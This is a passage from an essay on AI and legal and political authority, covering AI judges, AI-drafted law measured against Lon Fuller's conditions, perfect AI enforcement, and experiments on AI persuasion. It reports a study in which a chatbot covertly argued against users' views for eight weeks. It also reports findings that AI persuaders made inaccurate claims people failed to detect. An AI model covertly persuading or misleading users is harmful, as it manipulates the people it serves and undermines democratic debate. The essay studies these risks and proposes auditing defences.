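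In *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, also from 2019, Frank Pasquale argues that even excellent AI-written opinions would not be enough, because people are owed an explanation in ordinary language from a person who takes responsibility for it. When a judge sends a man to prison for ten years, the man can appeal, and newspapers can criticise the judge by name. The judge also lives under the same criminal law and knows roughly what it means to lose ten years.

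Ebrahimi Afrouzi, in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that an AI system could predict a good judge's decisions perfectly and still be unfit to judge, because its predictions would come from correlations between patterns in legal texts, while a valid ruling has to rest on reasons the law recognises. Posner similarly told his audience that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its decision.

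This objection is weaker than it seems because it also applies to people. The federal judges in the war crimes experiment responded to sympathy, which is not a recognised legal reason. Posner himself argues that judicial opinions tell an "official story" that differs from how judges really decide. If hidden motives disqualify AI systems, they should at least count against human judges.

Pasquale's point about responsibility is harder to answer, but its importance depends on the case. Two companies that want a quick ruling on a late delivery might be happy with a machine. The American Arbitration Association has already developed an AI-driven system for settling disputes, and parties to an arbitration have normally agreed to it. Their consent largely answers Estlund's question about who made the machine boss. A criminal defendant has given no such consent, and a human judge who signed whatever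 the system drafted would be little help to him, because the judge's review would be a formality, as human oversight of other AI systems can become.

AI could also weaken human judges' authority by arguing cases before them. Suttle and Lillis (2026) point out in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* that a good judge has to be open to persuasion, but not so open that the better advocate always wins. They devised a way to measure this in AI judges, using AI advocates of varying skill and 15 appeals on which human judges had disagreed. A similar test on human judges would be at least as useful. If a bank has a superhuman AI advocate and the customer suing it has an ordinary lawyer, the judge may keep her formal authority while the bank's software determines most of her rulings.

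### Laws that people cannot follow

Even an AI legislature with every right to make law might fail to produce anything that counts as law. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller told the story of King Rex, who tried to give his subjects laws and failed in eight ways. For example, Rex kept his code secret, and when he published it, nobody could understand it. Fuller concluded that laws must be general, public, clear, consistent, reasonably stable and possible to obey. They must also apply mainly to future conduct, and officials must enforce them as written. He argued that a ruler who failed completely at any one of these would have made no law.

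Kolt uses Fuller's conditions to describe four ways in which law made by superhuman AI could go wrong. Each of them could affect somebody who runs a bakery:

- The rules could change too fast. If the hygiene code changes every night, the baker can't know at six in the morning what it requires.
- The baker might not be able to understand them. A court could fine her and explain why in a form of reasoning that only other AI systems can follow.
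- They could be impossible to obey. The code might expect her to guard against every risk that an AI system could think of, including thousands that would never occur to a person.
- They could stop being general and public. The code might adjust itself in real time, so that the baker has a different rule from the café next door and neither can look it up.

Kolt thinks that rules of the last kind would amount to arbitrary power, which the rule of law exists to prevent.

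The first three problems are drafting failures, and human legislators make them too. Few people can read their own country's tax code. A constitution could require AI drafters to give six months' notice of any change, keep each law short enough to read, and test it on ordinary people first. An AI system clever enough to write an incomprehensible code could probably also write a very clear one, and Kolt accepts that AI might make law more consistent.

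The fourth problem is more tempting to accept, because flexible rules can be better. Some motorways already lower the speed limit when it rains. Those limits satisfy Fuller's conditions well enough, since they apply to every driver on the road and appear on a sign. A limit that took account of each driver's eyesight and reactions might save more lives, but no sign could display it, so drivers would have to rely on their own AI systems to find out what the law was.

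People might not mind laws they can't understand, since they already rely on lawyers. But Fuller thought that making rules for people treats them as responsible agents who can understand the rules and choose to follow them. A driver whose car announces a new speed limit every few seconds, for reasons she will never learn, is taking orders rather than being treated as that kind of agent. She may be safer, so Raz's test could again favour the AI system, but people could still have reason to object.

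Perfect enforcement would satisfy one of Fuller's conditions, that officials do exactly what the law says, better than any human police force could. Kolt's worry that it would also stop people from resisting bad laws is partly right. In 1879 Connecticut made it a crime to use contraceptives, but the state hardly ever prosecuted anyone. If AI agents had enforced the ban, they would have punished thousands of couples.

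But weak enforcement also helped the ban survive. In 1961 the US Supreme Court declined to rule on it, largely because the state was not enforcing it. Estelle Griswold then opened a birth control clinic in New Haven, a court fined her $100, and in 1965 the Supreme Court struck the law down. Full enforcement would have given somebody grounds to challenge the ban, and voters a reason to demand repeal, many years earlier. But people can respond this way only where courts and elections can still change the law. Kolt also fears that the companies or governments that control enforcement agents could direct them at their opponents, and people might then be unable to change the law through courts or elections.

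### Debate with a better persuader

Voters give legislators authority, and on Estlund's view they could in principle give some to an AI system. Either way, their choice counts for less if someone else has done their thinking for them. An AI system able to talk most people into accepting its rule could get their consent without deserving it.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), British participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters included four world champions who had helped to choose the topics and prepared for about eight hours. The AI systems' lead was 5.9 points over professional canvassers and 8.2 over ordinary people.

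In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while the AI system increased it by 21.3 pence. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would do no better than trained people at persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI system's advantage over professional canvassers makes that prediction look less likely to hold, although giving an extra 21 pence to charity hardly counts as acting against one's own interests.

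Hackenburg and colleagues traced most of the advantage to volume. The AI systems replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held an AI system to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. This suggests that the advantage from volume is limited, because people can read only so fast. A superhuman system might still find better arguments, but these experiments could not test that.

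The participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Democratic debate is supposed to help voters reject false claims, so this finding is more serious than the size of the effect.

The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

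Participants in these experiments had signed up for a conversation, but most people rarely argue with a chatbot about policy. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied more ordinary use by building a chatbot and recruiting 3,160 people to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject was relevant. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

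| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The hidden arguments had few chances to work because the subject came up in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users never encountered it. Even among those who did, the estimated effect was about a fifth as large as that of the open conversation. Users of the persuasive chatbot were also slightly more likely to call it biased and less willing to keep using it.

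Velez and colleagues told their chatbot to be subtle and changed only its instructions, whereas a company could train a model to persuade. They also chose a subject on which few Americans have firm opinions, which should have made persuasion easier. On balance, their study is good evidence that a chatbot company can't secretly sway an electorate today. It is weaker evidence about a future in which people ask AI systems for advice about everything, including how to vote, because users would then start the persuasive conversations themselves. According to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite, only about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 included a request for a voting recommendation.

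Both studies also suggest defences. Hidden persuasion has to appear somewhere in what a chatbot writes, so independent auditors could ask it the same questions every week and look for changes. Legislators could require campaign chatbots to write at human speed and length, limits that removed the AI's advantage over the coached debaters. However, this rule would also keep some true claims from voters who might want to hear them.
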